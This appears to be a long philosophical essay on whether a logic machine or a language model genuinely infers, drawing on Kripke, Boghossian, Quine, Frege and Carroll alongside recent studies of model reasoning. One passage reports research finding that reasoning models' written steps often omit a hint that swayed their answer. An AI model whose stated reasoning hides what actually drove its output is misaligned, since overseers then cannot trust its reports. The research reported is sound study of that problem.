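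Jared Warren more recently proposed counting only the answers that someone gives in normal situations, such as when they are sober and rested. For M, this might mean a steady voltage and a moderate temperature. The encyclopedia's objection is that such conditions could make it nearly certain that M will print the logically correct verdict without showing that M should print it. M might be a machine for computing some deviant function, but compute it incorrectly whenever conditions are normal. So an observer can discover any number of M's dispositions, but the dispositions don't show which of them determine its function.

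### The designer and the history of the design

People design most computers to run particular programs; most don't, as Kripke put it, fall from the sky. If M's makers wrote in its specification that it should print "follows" exactly when the conclusion follows, a burnt-out contact that causes a wrong verdict is a fault. An observer who appeals to the design, unlike one who appeals to dispositions, knows where to look, and can read the specification or ask the makers.

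Feser objects that the programmer's intention isn't a physical property of the machine. This is a serious problem for functionalists, because they need something to settle which program a brain is running, and no one programmed the brain. It needn't trouble someone verifying M, who can examine the specification as well as the machine. But M's programmers are finite too, and the sceptic can ask whether they meant "follows" or "quollows". Their intention can make M's function no more definite than their own meaning is.

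A related reply appeals to the history of a design, and holds that the function of a heart is to pump blood because pumping helped animals with hearts to survive. Burgess disagrees, arguing that an artificial heart has a purpose because its inventor gave it one, but that a natural heart merely pumps blood, since evolution has no intentions. Handfield and Bird are more hopeful, and mention evolutionary function as a possible answer to the privileging problem.

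The reply is easier to defend for machines. Suppose a company tried several circuits and kept M's because it gave correct verdicts. An observer who learns this from the company's records has a reason to call a burnt-out contact a fault, since burnt-out contacts played no part in the company's choice. But the company tried the circuits only on problems of limited length, for which "follows from" and "quollows from" agree. Buechner, as Feser reports him, makes the same objection about brains, arguing that any program natural selection might have given us has an alternative with equal survival value. M's history may therefore separate faults from normal running, but it can't fix which function M computes beyond the cases that affected the selection.

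### Simplicity

"Quollows" has a clause that "follows" lacks, and this looks like a good reason to prefer "follows". David Lewis made a similar suggestion about quus in 1983. In his view, adding, unlike quadding, is a way of going on in the same way when the numbers get big, and this objective difference makes addition a more eligible thing for someone to mean. Burgess compares the idea to the way a few light taps on a small part of a crystal's surface can split the whole crystal along a plane that was already there. But he admits that he can respond to such suggestions only with an incredulous stare.

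Kripke had doubts about simplicity as well. He pointed out that nobody had worked out the relevant measure of it, and that any human measure would itself need interpreting, so the sceptic could raise the same doubt about it. Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that would cover both physical properties and mathematical functions. Kripke and Crispin Wright also objected that people know what they mean by "plus" directly, without looking for the simplest explanation of their past sums.

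This last objection has little force for M, since an observer has to infer what M computes, and scientists regularly prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits. The observer should compare hypotheses about the whole mechanism, not just the verdicts, to avoid mistaking M's twin for M. Simplicity is then a workable method, and it favours "follows from". But the method finds a fact about M only if the simpler function is the one M really computes, as Lewis holds, and not just the one people find more convenient, and examining M won't settle whether he is right.

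### Whether machines are a special case

Kripke's argument was originally about a person, but Boghossian observes that it doesn't depend on what sort of thing has the meaning. If it works at all, it should work for anything that can mean something. Burgess notes that a person, unlike a machine, can at least say that they are multiplying. But the sceptic can ask what the person means by "multiplying".

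James Ross nevertheless used Kripke's example to argue for a deep difference between people and machines. His argument in *Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (Ross, 1992) is roughly as follows:

1. Some thinking has a definite logical form.
2. No physical process has a definite logical form.
3. So some thinking is not wholly physical.

Ross supports the first step with the example of modus ponens. Someone who really reasons by modus ponens is doing something that would preserve truth in every case of that form. Their reasoning wouldn't be valid if it were indeterminate whether they were using modus ponens or a form that can lead from truth to falsehood. For the second step, he uses functions like quus, including one that differs from addition only after the expected end of the universe. Kripke's sceptic concluded that there is no fact about whether a machine adds. Ross thinks instead that it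 doesn't add, since real adding has to be adding and not something incompatible with it. He says that a machine "adds the way puppets walk", although it may get the right results more reliably than people do. By the same argument, M would only be simulating logic.

Feser defends this argument in *Kripke, Ross, and the Immaterial Aspects of Thought* (2013) and holds that denying that our thoughts are definite is self-defeating. He was answering Peter Dillard, who had concluded in *Two Unsuccessful Arguments for Immaterialism* (2011) that Ross had not shown thinking to be immaterial. Dillard published another reply in 2014.

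The first step is hard to give up, since without it nobody seems to reason validly. But Kripke's sceptic questions that step, and calling a thought immaterial doesn't explain what makes it about plus rather than quus. Kripke considered the view that meaning plus is a primitive state, unlike any other, and found it desperate because it leaves the nature of that state a mystery. Even if Ross is right, the difference is of little use to an observer, who knows other people's reasoning only through speech, writing and other physical evidence. Ross himself says that successful answers don't always show whether someone has acquired the ability to add.

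Kripke called the conclusion that nobody means anything by their words "insane and intolerable". On Wittgenstein's behalf, he proposed that we may say someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with other people's often enough and their mistakes look like slips in a familiar procedure. We could judge M the same way. If M drops the fifth premise, it makes a recognisable sort of mistake, but if it reversed its verdict for every problem containing the letter Q, it would seem to be doing something else. This test doesn't require a hidden fact about the person or the machine. Boghossian and others object that the test is itself a rule, so there would have to be a fact about whether anyone had complied with it. If they are right, the test fails for people as well as for M.

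## Whether the machine infers or only gives right answers

Even if we set Kripke's doubt aside and grant that M computes "follows from", M might not infer anything, because it might only look up its verdicts in a table. To know whether a machine infers, an observer has to decide what counts as inferring, and philosophers disagree about that.

### Boghossian's taking condition

Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, describes someone who wakes up and remembers that it rained last night. They know that if it rained last night, the streets are wet, and they conclude that the streets are wet. He asks what makes this an inference and not just three thoughts in a row.

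The first two thoughts can cause the third without the thinker inferring it from them. In an example he takes from Alvin Plantinga, a man believes that he sees Aline, drops his coffee as a result, and so comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the last, but he didn't infer the stain from seeing Aline. Requiring a more direct cause doesn't help. Whenever a certain habitual depressive thinks that he is having fun, he goes straight on to think that there is so much suffering in the world, but he isn't inferring the second thought from the first.

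Boghossian thinks that the depressive doesn't treat his first thought as a reason for his second. He therefore proposes the Taking Condition, under which a thinker infers only if they take their premises to support their conclusion and draw the conclusion because of that. He thinks the condition also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, although it follows from them. Without seeing a proof, an ordinary person can't take the axioms to support the theorem.

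When M prints "follows", it reports that the premises support the conclusion, but it doesn't go on to draw the conclusion. The depressive, by contrast, reaches a new thought without any view about whether anything supports it. Even without a lookup table, M would at most assess other people's inferences. To meet Boghossian's condition, a machine would have to get from the premises to the conclusion itself.

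### What taking could be

Taking might be a further belief that the premises support the conclusion. But if that belief works as an extra premise, the thinker needs another belief that the longer list of premises supports the conclusion, and so on without end, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895.

Boghossian also suggested that taking consists in following a rule, such as modus ponens, but he then found a regress there too. Suppose someone follows the rule "answer any email that calls for an answer immediately". They know what the rule requires, notice that such an email has arrived, and infer that they must answer it now. If inferring requires following a rule, and following a rule requires inferring, nobody can make a first inference. In 2012 he concluded that we probably have to accept rule-following as a basic notion that nobody can analyse.

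Boghossian later became more hopeful. In *Delimiting the Boundaries of Inference* (2018), he suggests that people recognize without inference that modus ponens premises support their conclusion, because it simply strikes them that whenever such premises are true, the conclusion must be true too. He compares the way this guides them to a tennis player's intention to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left and a forehand if it comes to the right, which the player acts on during the rally without reasoning from it.

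Other philosophers had already suggested that taking is an intuition of this kind, and McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, had argued that this leaves most of the problems unsolved. Someone who has the intuition that premises support a conclusion seems to need the concept of support, and young children and animals may reason without it. It's also unclear how the intuition would lead anyone to the conclusion without acting as another premise. McHugh and Way admit that it would be very odd to say "p, so q, but p doesn't support q", but they think explaining this requires at most a weaker condition, that a reasoner does not take the premises *not* to support the conclusion. Wright (2012) agrees with Boghossian that unconscious processes wouldn't satisfy the Taking Condition, but thinks we should drop the condition. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*,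 argues that the condition can't plausibly explain all the knowledge people ordinarily gain by inference.

An observer who accepts the condition can use a criterion that Boghossian quotes from the philosopher Philip Pettit. Pettit held that a robot can't reason if it has no attitudes towards propositions as such, because it then can't ask itself whether one proposition is consistent with another and let the answer guide what it believes. So the observer should look for a state inside the machine that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, and then check whether the machine reaches the conclusion because of that state.

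### Rules built into the machine

Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum (2017), in *Inferential Transitions*, ask for less. They describe a "bare inferential transition" from one state to another, which has three requirements:

- Both states have parts arranged as the words of a sentence are, unlike the parts of a picture.
- The system has a built-in rule that leads from states with the first structure to states with the second, whatever the states are about.
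- Nothing else is responsible for the transition.

A rule is built into a system if the system always makes the corresponding transition unless something interferes, such as a blow to the head. The system doesn't have to represent the rule anywhere, which avoids Carroll's regress. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum set aside Kripke's doubts about such rules.

Inference and association respond differently to evidence. Someone who learns that bananas are really red, and that the yellow ones were part of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. The same evidence doesn't break the person's association between bananas and yellow, which fades only when they repeatedly encounter one without the other.

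They also argue that inference needn't be conscious. In an experiment they cite, Reverberi and colleagues (2012) showed people "if p then q" for two and a half seconds and then flashed "p" for a twentieth of a second, too briefly for them to notice. This made "q" easier to process. Flashing "q" instead did not make "p" easier to process, although the first sentence had mentioned both. So the effect followed modus ponens and didn't come just from having seen the words.

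On this account the depressive still isn't inferring, because no logical rule leads from fun to suffering. The half-gigabyte M isn't inferring either, because each pair of lists has its own stored answer, which someone could change without affecting the rest. An observer should therefore look for a mechanism that handles every argument of the same form in the same way.

Hilary Kornblith's account is even less demanding. He counts as inference any transition between representations that depends on their content. A piping plover pretends to have a broken wing to lure predators from its nest, but stops doing this for an animal it has learned is harmless. Kornblith calls this reasoning. Boghossian objects that the depressive's thoughts depend on their content too, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that early visual processing follows rules that aren't logical ones. If Kornblith is right,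 a great many machines infer, and an observer has little left to test.

### Changing the words and keeping the logic

Language models make this a practical question. A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, using patterns learned from an enormous amount of text. Nobody programs modus ponens into it, but its output often looks like the five-line proof of R in the first section, and the conclusion often does follow. The model may have acquired something like a rule in training, or it may be reproducing arguments that resemble ones it was trained on.

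One way to test whether a machine infers is to change a problem's names, numbers or subject while keeping its logic the same. In *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Iman Mirzadeh and colleagues did this with school arithmetic problems, and also added irrelevant remarks. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but some models subtracted the five small kiwis. Accuracy fell by up to 65% when the researchers added such remarks. Those models are now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but the method is still good.

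If a model gives the right answer however the observer rewords the problem, it can't have stored the answer to one particular wording. It might still be using a shortcut that survives the rewording. Suppose every test argument has one of these two forms:

- If the pump is running, the light is on. The pump is running. So the light is on.
- If the pump is running, the light is on. The light is on. So the pump is running.

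A machine could get all of these right by printing "follows" whenever the conclusion matches the end of the first premise. Replacing pumps and lights with anything else won't expose this shortcut. But if the observer changes the second premise of the first argument to "the pump is not running", the machine will still print "follows", wrongly. So the observer has to vary the logic as well as the words, and guess which shortcuts the machine might be using.

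Failure is hard to interpret too. People are more likely to accept an invalid argument if they already believe its conclusion, and Lampinen and colleagues found in 2024 that language models had the same bias. Nobody concludes from this bias that people never infer. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would say that a thinker can have a rule and sometimes fail to apply it because another process interferes. A model that gets the problem about five small kiwis wrong might also have a rule it failed to apply, or it might have no rule at all, and its answers alone may not show which.

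### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Another approach is to make a problem longer without changing its rules. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple did this in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) with reasoning models, language models trained to write out steps before answering. They wanted to avoid published exams because a model may have seen the questions in training. They had noticed that models did worse on a 2025 mathematics competition than on the 2024 one, although people did better.

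"The Illusion of Thinking" used four puzzles. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, so each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves. In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The other two puzzles involved jumping checkers and stacking blocks. A simulator checked every move.

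The researchers ran each model 25 times on each puzzle at each size. They compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its written reasoning on and off, and DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with its ordinary model V3. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini on final answers. The ordinary models did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, the reasoning models did better on somewhat harder ones, and beyond a certain size every model's accuracy fell to about zero. Near that size, the reasoning models also began to write less, though they were well below their output limit.

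Two details seem more informative than the collapse itself. When the researchers put a correct procedure for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt for the model to carry out, it still failed at about the same number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but made its first mistake before move 50 with twelve. Someone following the standard procedure and making occasional slips would have no reason to go wrong earlier with the larger stack.

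Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that much of this came from the design of the test. He credits the language model Claude Opus with most of the writing. His clearest point is that in River Crossing, the researchers marked the models wrong for failing to solve puzzles that have no solution. The tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three people, but with that boat the puzzle can't be solved for more than five pairs.

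He also pointed out that long solutions need a lot of text. At about ten tokens a move, a fifteen-disk solution would take some 328,000 tokens, and the models were limited to 64,000. Even a tiny error rate becomes serious over a long answer. If a machine gets 99.99% of its tokens right and its errors are independent, it has only a 37% chance of getting 10,000 in a row right.

But Lawsen himself calculates that the token limit leaves room for about twelve disks, and most models failed before nine. Eight disks need only 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens. He suggests that the models stopped early because they misjudged how much they could write, and cites someone else's replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". This would explain answers that break off, but not a wrong move before move 50.

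Lawsen then asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o3, for a short program that would print the solution for fifteen disks. He reports very high accuracy, though he says he couldn't afford enough trials for a strong statistical result. So the models could produce a correct general method. But many textbooks contain programs for the Tower of Hanoi, so the test doesn't rule out that the models reproduced one from memory.

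The reply weakens the River Crossing result for three pairs the least. This version can be solved in eleven moves, so neither an unsolvable puzzle nor a long answer can explain the failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed it but got almost everything right on the five-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 31 moves. Lawsen observes that a puzzle with a short solution can still be hard, because the player has more choices at each move. Shojaee and colleagues answer that an eleven-move solution still leaves far fewer possibilities to search than a 255-move one. They suspect the models had seen few examples of River Crossing in training.

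If they are right, Claude 3.7 Sonnet depended heavily on having seen similar puzzles. This is evidence against its having a general method for planning, but not against its having a narrower rule, such as modus ponens. The evidence also concerns models from early 2025, and later models may solve all these puzzles. An observer who saw this could rule out a fixed store of solutions for the sizes tested, but would still need to find out whether the models had learned to plan or had practised on these puzzles.

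### Whether the written steps produce the answer

Reasoning models write out their steps, so an observer can check whether the steps are valid. If they are, the observer knows that a valid argument exists for the answer, but not whether the model used that argument to reach it. The same problem arises with people. Boghossian considers the view that someone's reason for a belief is whatever they would give as their reason if asked. He replies that what they say may be very good evidence of their reason, but saying it can't make it their reason, because a reason has to have helped cause the belief.

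In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint pointing to a particular answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured it. If a model switched to the suggested answer, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written steps mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. In the other cases, a reader would have seen an argument for the answer but no sign of the hint's influence.

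Although this shows that the written steps can leave out something that mattered, writing them still lets a model solve some problems that it can't solve in one go, because it can use what it has already written. But the steps can help even when they don't make sense. Kaya Stechly and colleagues (2025) trained small models to write out a search for a path through a maze before giving the path. The models sometimes found a correct path after writing an invalid search. Other models, trained on searches that belonged to different mazes, did about as well, and in some cases better.

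An observer can test a particular answer more directly by changing one of the written steps and letting the model continue. Suppose a model has written "the pump is running, so the light is on, so the alarm is off", and the observer changes the middle step to "so the light is off". If the final answer changes to match, it depends on that step, and the model didn't just add the argument to an answer it had already reached. If the answer never changes, it probably doesn't depend on the written argument.

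Even a model that passes this test every time might only be associating one step with the next. The depressive's thought about suffering does depend on his thought about fun, and he would be truthful if he wrote both down in order. To distinguish a rule from an association, the observer has to find out which feature of one step leads to the next.

### Looking for the rule inside

Researchers can do this by examining the model's internals, just as an observer could open M to look for a counter. Most language models are transformers, networks that process text in layers. Components called attention heads carry information from one position in the text to another. A researcher who suspects a certain head carries the value of a variable can alter what it carries and see whether the output changes as expected.

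Yiwei Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short programs with lines like "a = 7", "b = a" and "c = b", and asked it for the value of one variable. Finding the answer could take up to four steps, and each program also contained irrelevant chains of variables. Early in training, the model used a shortcut that favoured assignments near the start of the program. Later it developed a mechanism that followed the correct chain one link at a time, whatever the variables and numbers were. When the researchers altered the information passing between positions, the answers changed as they should if the model was using this mechanism.

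This is much stronger evidence of a rule than correct answers could be, because it rules out both a memorised list of programs and the earlier shortcut. But the researchers trained the transformer only on these small programs, so a model trained on ordinary text might not do the same.

Geonhee Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how language models complete syllogisms such as "all A are B; all B are C; therefore all A are …". They found a group of components that helped produce the right ending whatever the letters stood for, partly by suppressing B, the term that the two premises share. Other components encoded knowledge about the world and could override this mechanism when a conclusion followed from the premises but was false.

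The result fits Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account well. They say a mistake in inference happens when another system, or a fault at a lower level, interrupts a system that has the rule. On that description, the model has a rule for syllogisms and its knowledge sometimes interferes with it. But an observer could equally describe the whole model as a machine for producing believable conclusions, with a component that usually makes them valid. This is Handfield and Bird's privileging problem again. The observer needs a reason for saying that the component, and not the whole model, determines what the model does.

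Finding a meaningful state inside a model doesn't show that the model follows a general rule. In 2023, researchers found that a transformer trained only on records of moves in the board game Othello had a map of the board in its internal state. When they changed a square on the map, the model's next move was legal for the altered board. Later work suggested that the model updated this map using many separate local rules, some of which conflicted, rather than one general procedure. A model might handle logic the same way and still get nearly every answer right.

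### Whether passing every test would be enough

Suppose a model gives the right answer however the observer changes the words or the logic, its answers depend on the steps it writes, and researchers have traced each step to a mechanism that works on the form of the sentences. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum could still ask whether its internal states have parts arranged like the words of a sentence. A language model stores information as long lists of numbers, and researchers disagree about whether these lists have that kind of structure. The observer could also give the model a new fact that undermines one of its premises, and see whether it drops the conclusions that depended on that premise and keeps the others. If it passed this test as well, I would see little reason to deny that it makes bare inferential transitions.

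The Taking Condition is harder to satisfy. The observer would also have to find a state that represents the premises as supporting the conclusion, not one that merely tracks whether the conclusion is true or believable. They could then switch this state off without changing the premises. If the model stopped drawing the conclusion, the state would be doing roughly what Boghossian says taking does. None of the three kinds of test checks for such a state, so a model could pass them all without having one.

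Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum think the gap is smaller than this because, in their view, a bare inferential transition already involves an implicit form of taking. For explicit taking, they add that the thinker must be disposed to endorse the transition. A language model will readily write "yes, that follows" when asked, but it was trained on text in which people write such things. The observer would therefore have to test whether the endorsement depends on the argument's form, as with the original answer.

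For Boghossian, even finding the right state wouldn't show that a machine infers. Inference in his sense is a change in what someone believes, and philosophers disagree about whether language models believe anything. It is also an act that the reasoner could have done differently, so we can hold them responsible for doing it badly. Boghossian excludes machines because we hold at most their designers, builders or users responsible. An observer can't learn from a machine's internals whether it deserves blame for a bad argument, and people could start or stop blaming machines without anything inside the machines changing.

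## The observer's own logic as the standard

All the tests so far end with an observer comparing a machine's verdict with their own. To do this, the observer has to know what the machine's signs mean and use their own logic as the standard. If they also use that logic to interpret the signs, they might never find a machine illogical, because they could always blame the translation. And if nobody can justify the standard without relying on it, a verdict against a machine may seem arbitrary.

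### Finding the sign for "and"

Suppose an observer finds a logic machine whose makers left no manual. It has sensors on some pumps and lights, and it takes sentences in a code the observer can't read. It lights a green lamp when it accepts a sentence and a red lamp when it rejects one. One sign in the code, "ka", always stands between two sentences, and the observer wants to know whether it means "and".

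In 1960 the American philosopher W. V. Quine described a method for a similar problem. He imagined a linguist among people whose language nobody has ever translated. The linguist tries out sentences on a speaker and notes whether the speaker assents or dissents. Quine gave a criterion for each of these signs:

- **"Not"** turns any short sentence that the speaker assents to into one they dissent from, and vice versa.
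- **"And"** makes compounds that the speaker assents to always and only when they are prepared to assent to both parts.
- **"Or"** makes compounds that the speaker dissents from always and only when they are prepared to dissent from both parts.

He restricted the tests to short sentences because long ones confuse people. If the green lamp comes on for "X ka Y" exactly when it comes on for both X and Y, "ka" means "and".

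This assumes that the observer knows which lamp means acceptance and which means rejection. If green means rejection, the same responses show that the machine rejects "X ka Y" exactly when it rejects both parts, so "ka" means "or". The same thing happened when we swapped the meanings of high and low voltage. To find out which lamp means acceptance, the observer has to look beyond the code, for example at what people do when the green lamp comes on.

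Quine used his criteria to argue against the idea that some peoples have a "prelogical" mentality and accept contradictions. Suppose a linguist reports that certain speakers assent to "p and not p". If the linguist has translated "and" correctly, these speakers would assent to both p and "not p". If the linguist has also translated "not" correctly, they would dissent from "not p", because they assent to p. So they would both assent to and dissent from "not p". But the linguist's only evidence for these translations was that the speakers' responses fitted the criteria, and now they don't. Quine concluded that the linguist has probably mistranslated something, since bad translation is more likely than such extreme silliness.

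We do the same with our neighbours. When someone answers "yes and no", we assume they mean yes in one sense and no in another.

Quine thought that behaviour could settle the translation of signs like "and", "or" and "not", but not of "all". To translate a sentence as "all rabbits are timid", the linguist has to know which things the speakers' word applies to. Behaviour can't show this, because speakers would respond the same way to a passing rabbit whether their word meant "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit". Quine later doubted that behaviour could settle the translation of even every sign like "and", "or" and "not". M handles only propositional logic, so the problem of translating "all" doesn't arise for it.

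### Whether charity can save every machine

In philosophy, the "principle of charity" is the policy of preferring translations that make speakers mostly right. If an observer could apply it without limit, every machine would count as logical.

Suppose a machine prints "follows" for both of these:

- If P then L. P. So L.
- If P then L. L. So P.

The second is invalid when "if … then" has its usual meaning. A charitable observer will notice that both would be valid if the machine's sign meant "if and only if". They can test whether it does by entering L as the only premise and "if P then L" as the conclusion. The conclusion follows on the usual meaning, because "if P then L" is true in every row of the truth table where L is true. It doesn't follow if the sign means "if and only if", because P might be false.

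If the machine prints "does not follow", the new translation has passed a test it could have failed. If it prints "follows", no truth table for the sign makes all three verdicts right. In the row where P is false and L is true, the compound has to be false, or the second inference would lead from true premises to a false conclusion. But it also has to be true, or the third inference would do the same.

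The observer could instead take "follows" to mean only "could be true together with the premises", which would make all three verdicts right. But then the machine should also print "follows" when given L as the only premise and P as the conclusion. If it prints "does not follow", this translation fails too.

As a last resort, the observer could let a sign mean different things in different problems. The anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski translated the same word differently from one occurrence to the next to avoid attributing contradictions to the islanders he studied. Some words do have several meanings, but an observer who allows this without limit can make any verdict right, and then can't use the translation to predict what the machine will print next. Anyone who wants to use the machine needs a translation that allows such predictions. If the machine makes mistakes under every translation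 that does, the observer can fairly call it illogical.

### A machine that rejects "p or not p"

Some machines give different answers from M because they use a different logic. In intuitionistic logic, which grew out of the work of the Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer, asserting "p or q" requires a way to prove one of the two, and asserting "not p" requires a proof that p leads to a contradiction. So if p is a conjecture that nobody knows how to prove or refute, nobody can yet assert "p or not p". If a user enters "p or not p" as a conclusion without any premises, an intuitionistic machine prints "does not follow", while M prints "follows" because the statement is true in every row of its truth table.

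Quine thought that people who seem to reject our logical laws are probably giving old words new meanings. That is plausible here, since intuitionists explain "or" and "not" in terms of proof rather than truth tables. But his criteria don't detect the change. If dissenting from a sentence amounts to assenting to its negation, the intuitionist's "and", "or" and "not" satisfy all three criteria as he worded them. An observer who relied on these criteria alone would translate the machine's sign as "or" and then find that the machine does not assent to a logical truth.

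More tests would show the observer that the machine doesn't deny "p or not p", because it also prints "does not follow" for "not (p or not p)". It accepts "not not (p or not p)" by the following reasoning. Suppose "not (p or not p)". Then p leads to a contradiction, because p gives "p or not p". So "not p" follows. But "not p" also gives "p or not p", which contradicts what we supposed.

Valery Glivenko proved in 1929 that this pattern holds throughout propositional logic. A conclusion follows by truth tables exactly when its double negation follows intuitionistically. So an observer who knows this can put "not not" in front of each conclusion and get M's verdicts from the intuitionistic machine. The observer can check that machine thoroughly without adopting its logic or accusing it of bad reasoning. If it accepted "not (p or not p)", it would be wrong by both classical and intuitionistic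 standards.

### Occasional mistakes and labelled keys

A machine that errs only occasionally is easier for the observer to judge. If it gets one problem in a thousand wrong, with no pattern, the observer could translate those verdicts as correct only by making a separate exception for each one, and would need another after every new mistake. Quine himself would not reject a translation just because a speaker had got confused. He favoured charity in translation because people are rarely very silly, but the observer can often find out how likely a machine is to have a fault. If one of its electrical contacts occasionally works loose, and the wrong verdicts come at those moments, the fault explains them much better than a strange meaning does.

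M's designers also decided what its keys mean and wrote this in a manual, whereas Quine's linguist has only the speakers' responses. Suppose someone at the factory wires the "and" key to work as "or". A user enters "P and L" as the premise and P as the conclusion, and the machine prints "does not follow". This verdict is right if the sign means "or", as it does by Quine's criteria, but wrong if it means "and", as it does by the manual. Users who go by the label will be misled, so an observer working for them should go by the manual. Kripke's sceptic can still ask what the designers meant, but the observer no longer counts the machine's mistakes as evidence for a translation that would make them correct.

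Language models fall somewhere between these cases. Nobody stipulated what "and" means in a model's output, but people read it as English, so it is reasonable to judge the output by what the word means to them.

### Frege's beings

In the preface to *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (1893), the German logician Gottlob Frege imagined beings whose laws of thought contradict ours, so that they often reach opposite results. Translation can't explain away this conflict. *Do Logical Aliens Think?* (Willert, 2024) cites Joan Weiner's definition of them as beings who could understand a basic law of logic and still reject it. Making many mistakes isn't enough to meet this definition, since someone can accept a law and misapply it.

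Frege argued against logicians who thought that the laws of logic describe how people actually think. If there were beings who thought against our laws, these logicians would have to say that one set of laws holds for us and another for them. Frege said that such beings would show a "hitherto unknown kind of madness". He thought that logical laws prescribe how anyone who wants to reach the truth should think, and that they hold whether or not anyone obeys them. *Logical Aliens?* (2022) defends his position that such beings would be in error.

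Frege also wrote that we have to acknowledge the basic laws if we don't want to give up judging. Commentators therefore disagree about whether his beings think badly or don't think at all. James Conant and David Cerbone read him as holding that nothing counts as thinking unless it conforms to logic. On that reading, a student who makes a slip in a proof has stopped thinking. Baker and Hacker read him as holding that the beings do think, though very badly. Willert takes a middle position, that thinkers can break the laws of logic as long as they acknowledge them and are sensitive to them. Similarly, a chess player who absent-mindedly makes an illegal knight move is still playing chess, but someone who rejects the rules is not.

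An observer can check M's answers without deciding whether a machine that systematically accepts invalid inferences is thinking badly or not thinking at all, because its answers are wrong either way. The dispute matters more for the claim that M infers. If Willert is right about what thinking requires, a machine must do more than conform to the laws of logic, and one that conforms only by looking up its verdicts is probably not thinking.

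Frege's beings could call us mad in return. Frege would answer that at most one side is right, whatever either side believes. That seems correct, but observers can't infer from it that they are the ones who are right. To show that, they would want a justification of their own laws of logic.

### Carroll's regress

In 1895, Carroll, in *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, showed how an attempt to justify an inference can go on for ever. Lewis Carroll, best known for *Alice in Wonderland*, was also a logician. His Tortoise asks Achilles to write down part of an argument from Euclid:

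- **A.** Two things that are equal to a third thing are equal to each other.
- **B.** Two sides of this triangle are both equal to a third thing.
- **Z.** Those two sides are equal to each other.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not the hypothetical statement "if A and B are true, Z must be true", and challenges Achilles to force it, by logic, to accept Z. Achilles asks it to accept the hypothetical. The Tortoise agrees once Achilles has written it down as C. Achilles now thinks the Tortoise must accept Z, because Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise points out that this is another hypothetical, "if A and B and C are true, Z must be true", which someone might also fail to see. Achilles writes it down as D.

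When the Tortoise still won't accept Z, Achilles replies that Logic would force him to. The Tortoise says that anything Logic tells him is worth writing down, and has Achilles add the new hypothetical as E. When the narrator returns some months later, Achilles is still writing. The Tortoise thinks they have reached a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

The Tortoise accepts every premise but infers nothing from them. The five-line proof of R in the first section would get stuck in the same way if we took modus ponens out of its formal system. We could add "if P, and if P then Q, then Q" as a premise, but however many premises like this we added, nobody could get from them to Q without a rule. A rule is what permits someone to write down a new line.

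Rapaport (2010), in *Re*, a short note on Carroll's dialogue, takes the lesson to be that rules of inference cannot be premises. A machine can store any number of statements about modus ponens, but given P and "if P then Q", it won't write down Q until some instruction or circuit makes it do so.

Kripke raised a related difficulty, now known as the adoption problem. Suppose someone has never inferred a particular case from a general statement, and we tell them that every general statement implies each of its particular cases. This rule is itself a general statement, so to apply it to "all ravens are black", they would need the kind of inference they can't yet make. They therefore can't acquire this way of reasoning just by accepting that it is valid. An engineer, however, can build the rule into a machine that hasn't first accepted anything.

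Carroll left open what follows from his story. The Tortoise can keep Achilles from reaching Z only because Achilles agrees that, before moving from A and B to Z, one must accept a statement that the move is valid. Anyone who imposes this condition on every inference will never finish one. Some readers conclude that nobody can justify any inference, but that conclusion depends on accepting the condition. Premise (5) of the central argument, that nothing resting on something unverified counts as verification, imposes a similar condition if it requires an observer to certify each rule before using it. An observer can reasonably refuse this condition, but refusing it doesn't show that the observer's rules are good, since someone with a bad rule could refuse it too.

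### Using modus ponens to justify modus ponens

Rapaport also reports a view that he attributes to Wisdom, another reader of Carroll. On this view, further arguments can't justify a rule like modus ponens, but truth tables can, by showing that it never leads from truth to falsehood. Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, considers a justification of this kind, which we can write as follows:

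1. Suppose that P is true and "if P then L" is true.
2. By the truth table, if P is true and "if P then L" is true, then L is true.
3. So L is true.

P and L could be any statements, so modus ponens always preserves truth. But the step from lines 1 and 2 to line 3 is itself modus ponens. Line 1 is X, line 2 is "if X then Y", and line 3 is Y, where X is "P is true and 'if P then L' is true" and Y is "L is true".

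The argument is rule-circular, because it uses the rule it is supposed to justify. It doesn't assume its conclusion as a premise, since neither line 1 nor line 2 mentions validity. But it would not persuade the Tortoise, who could accept both lines and still not draw the conclusion.

An observer might claim to see that modus ponens is valid without inferring it. Boghossian objected in 2001 that calling this "intuition" only names what we wanted to explain, although by 2018 he gave a larger role to recognising validity without inference. He also rejected the idea that we know a rule is valid because we can't conceive of a counterexample. For instance, we can't conceive of a married bachelor because we reason that a bachelor is an unmarried man and that an unmarried man is unmarried, so no bachelor is married.

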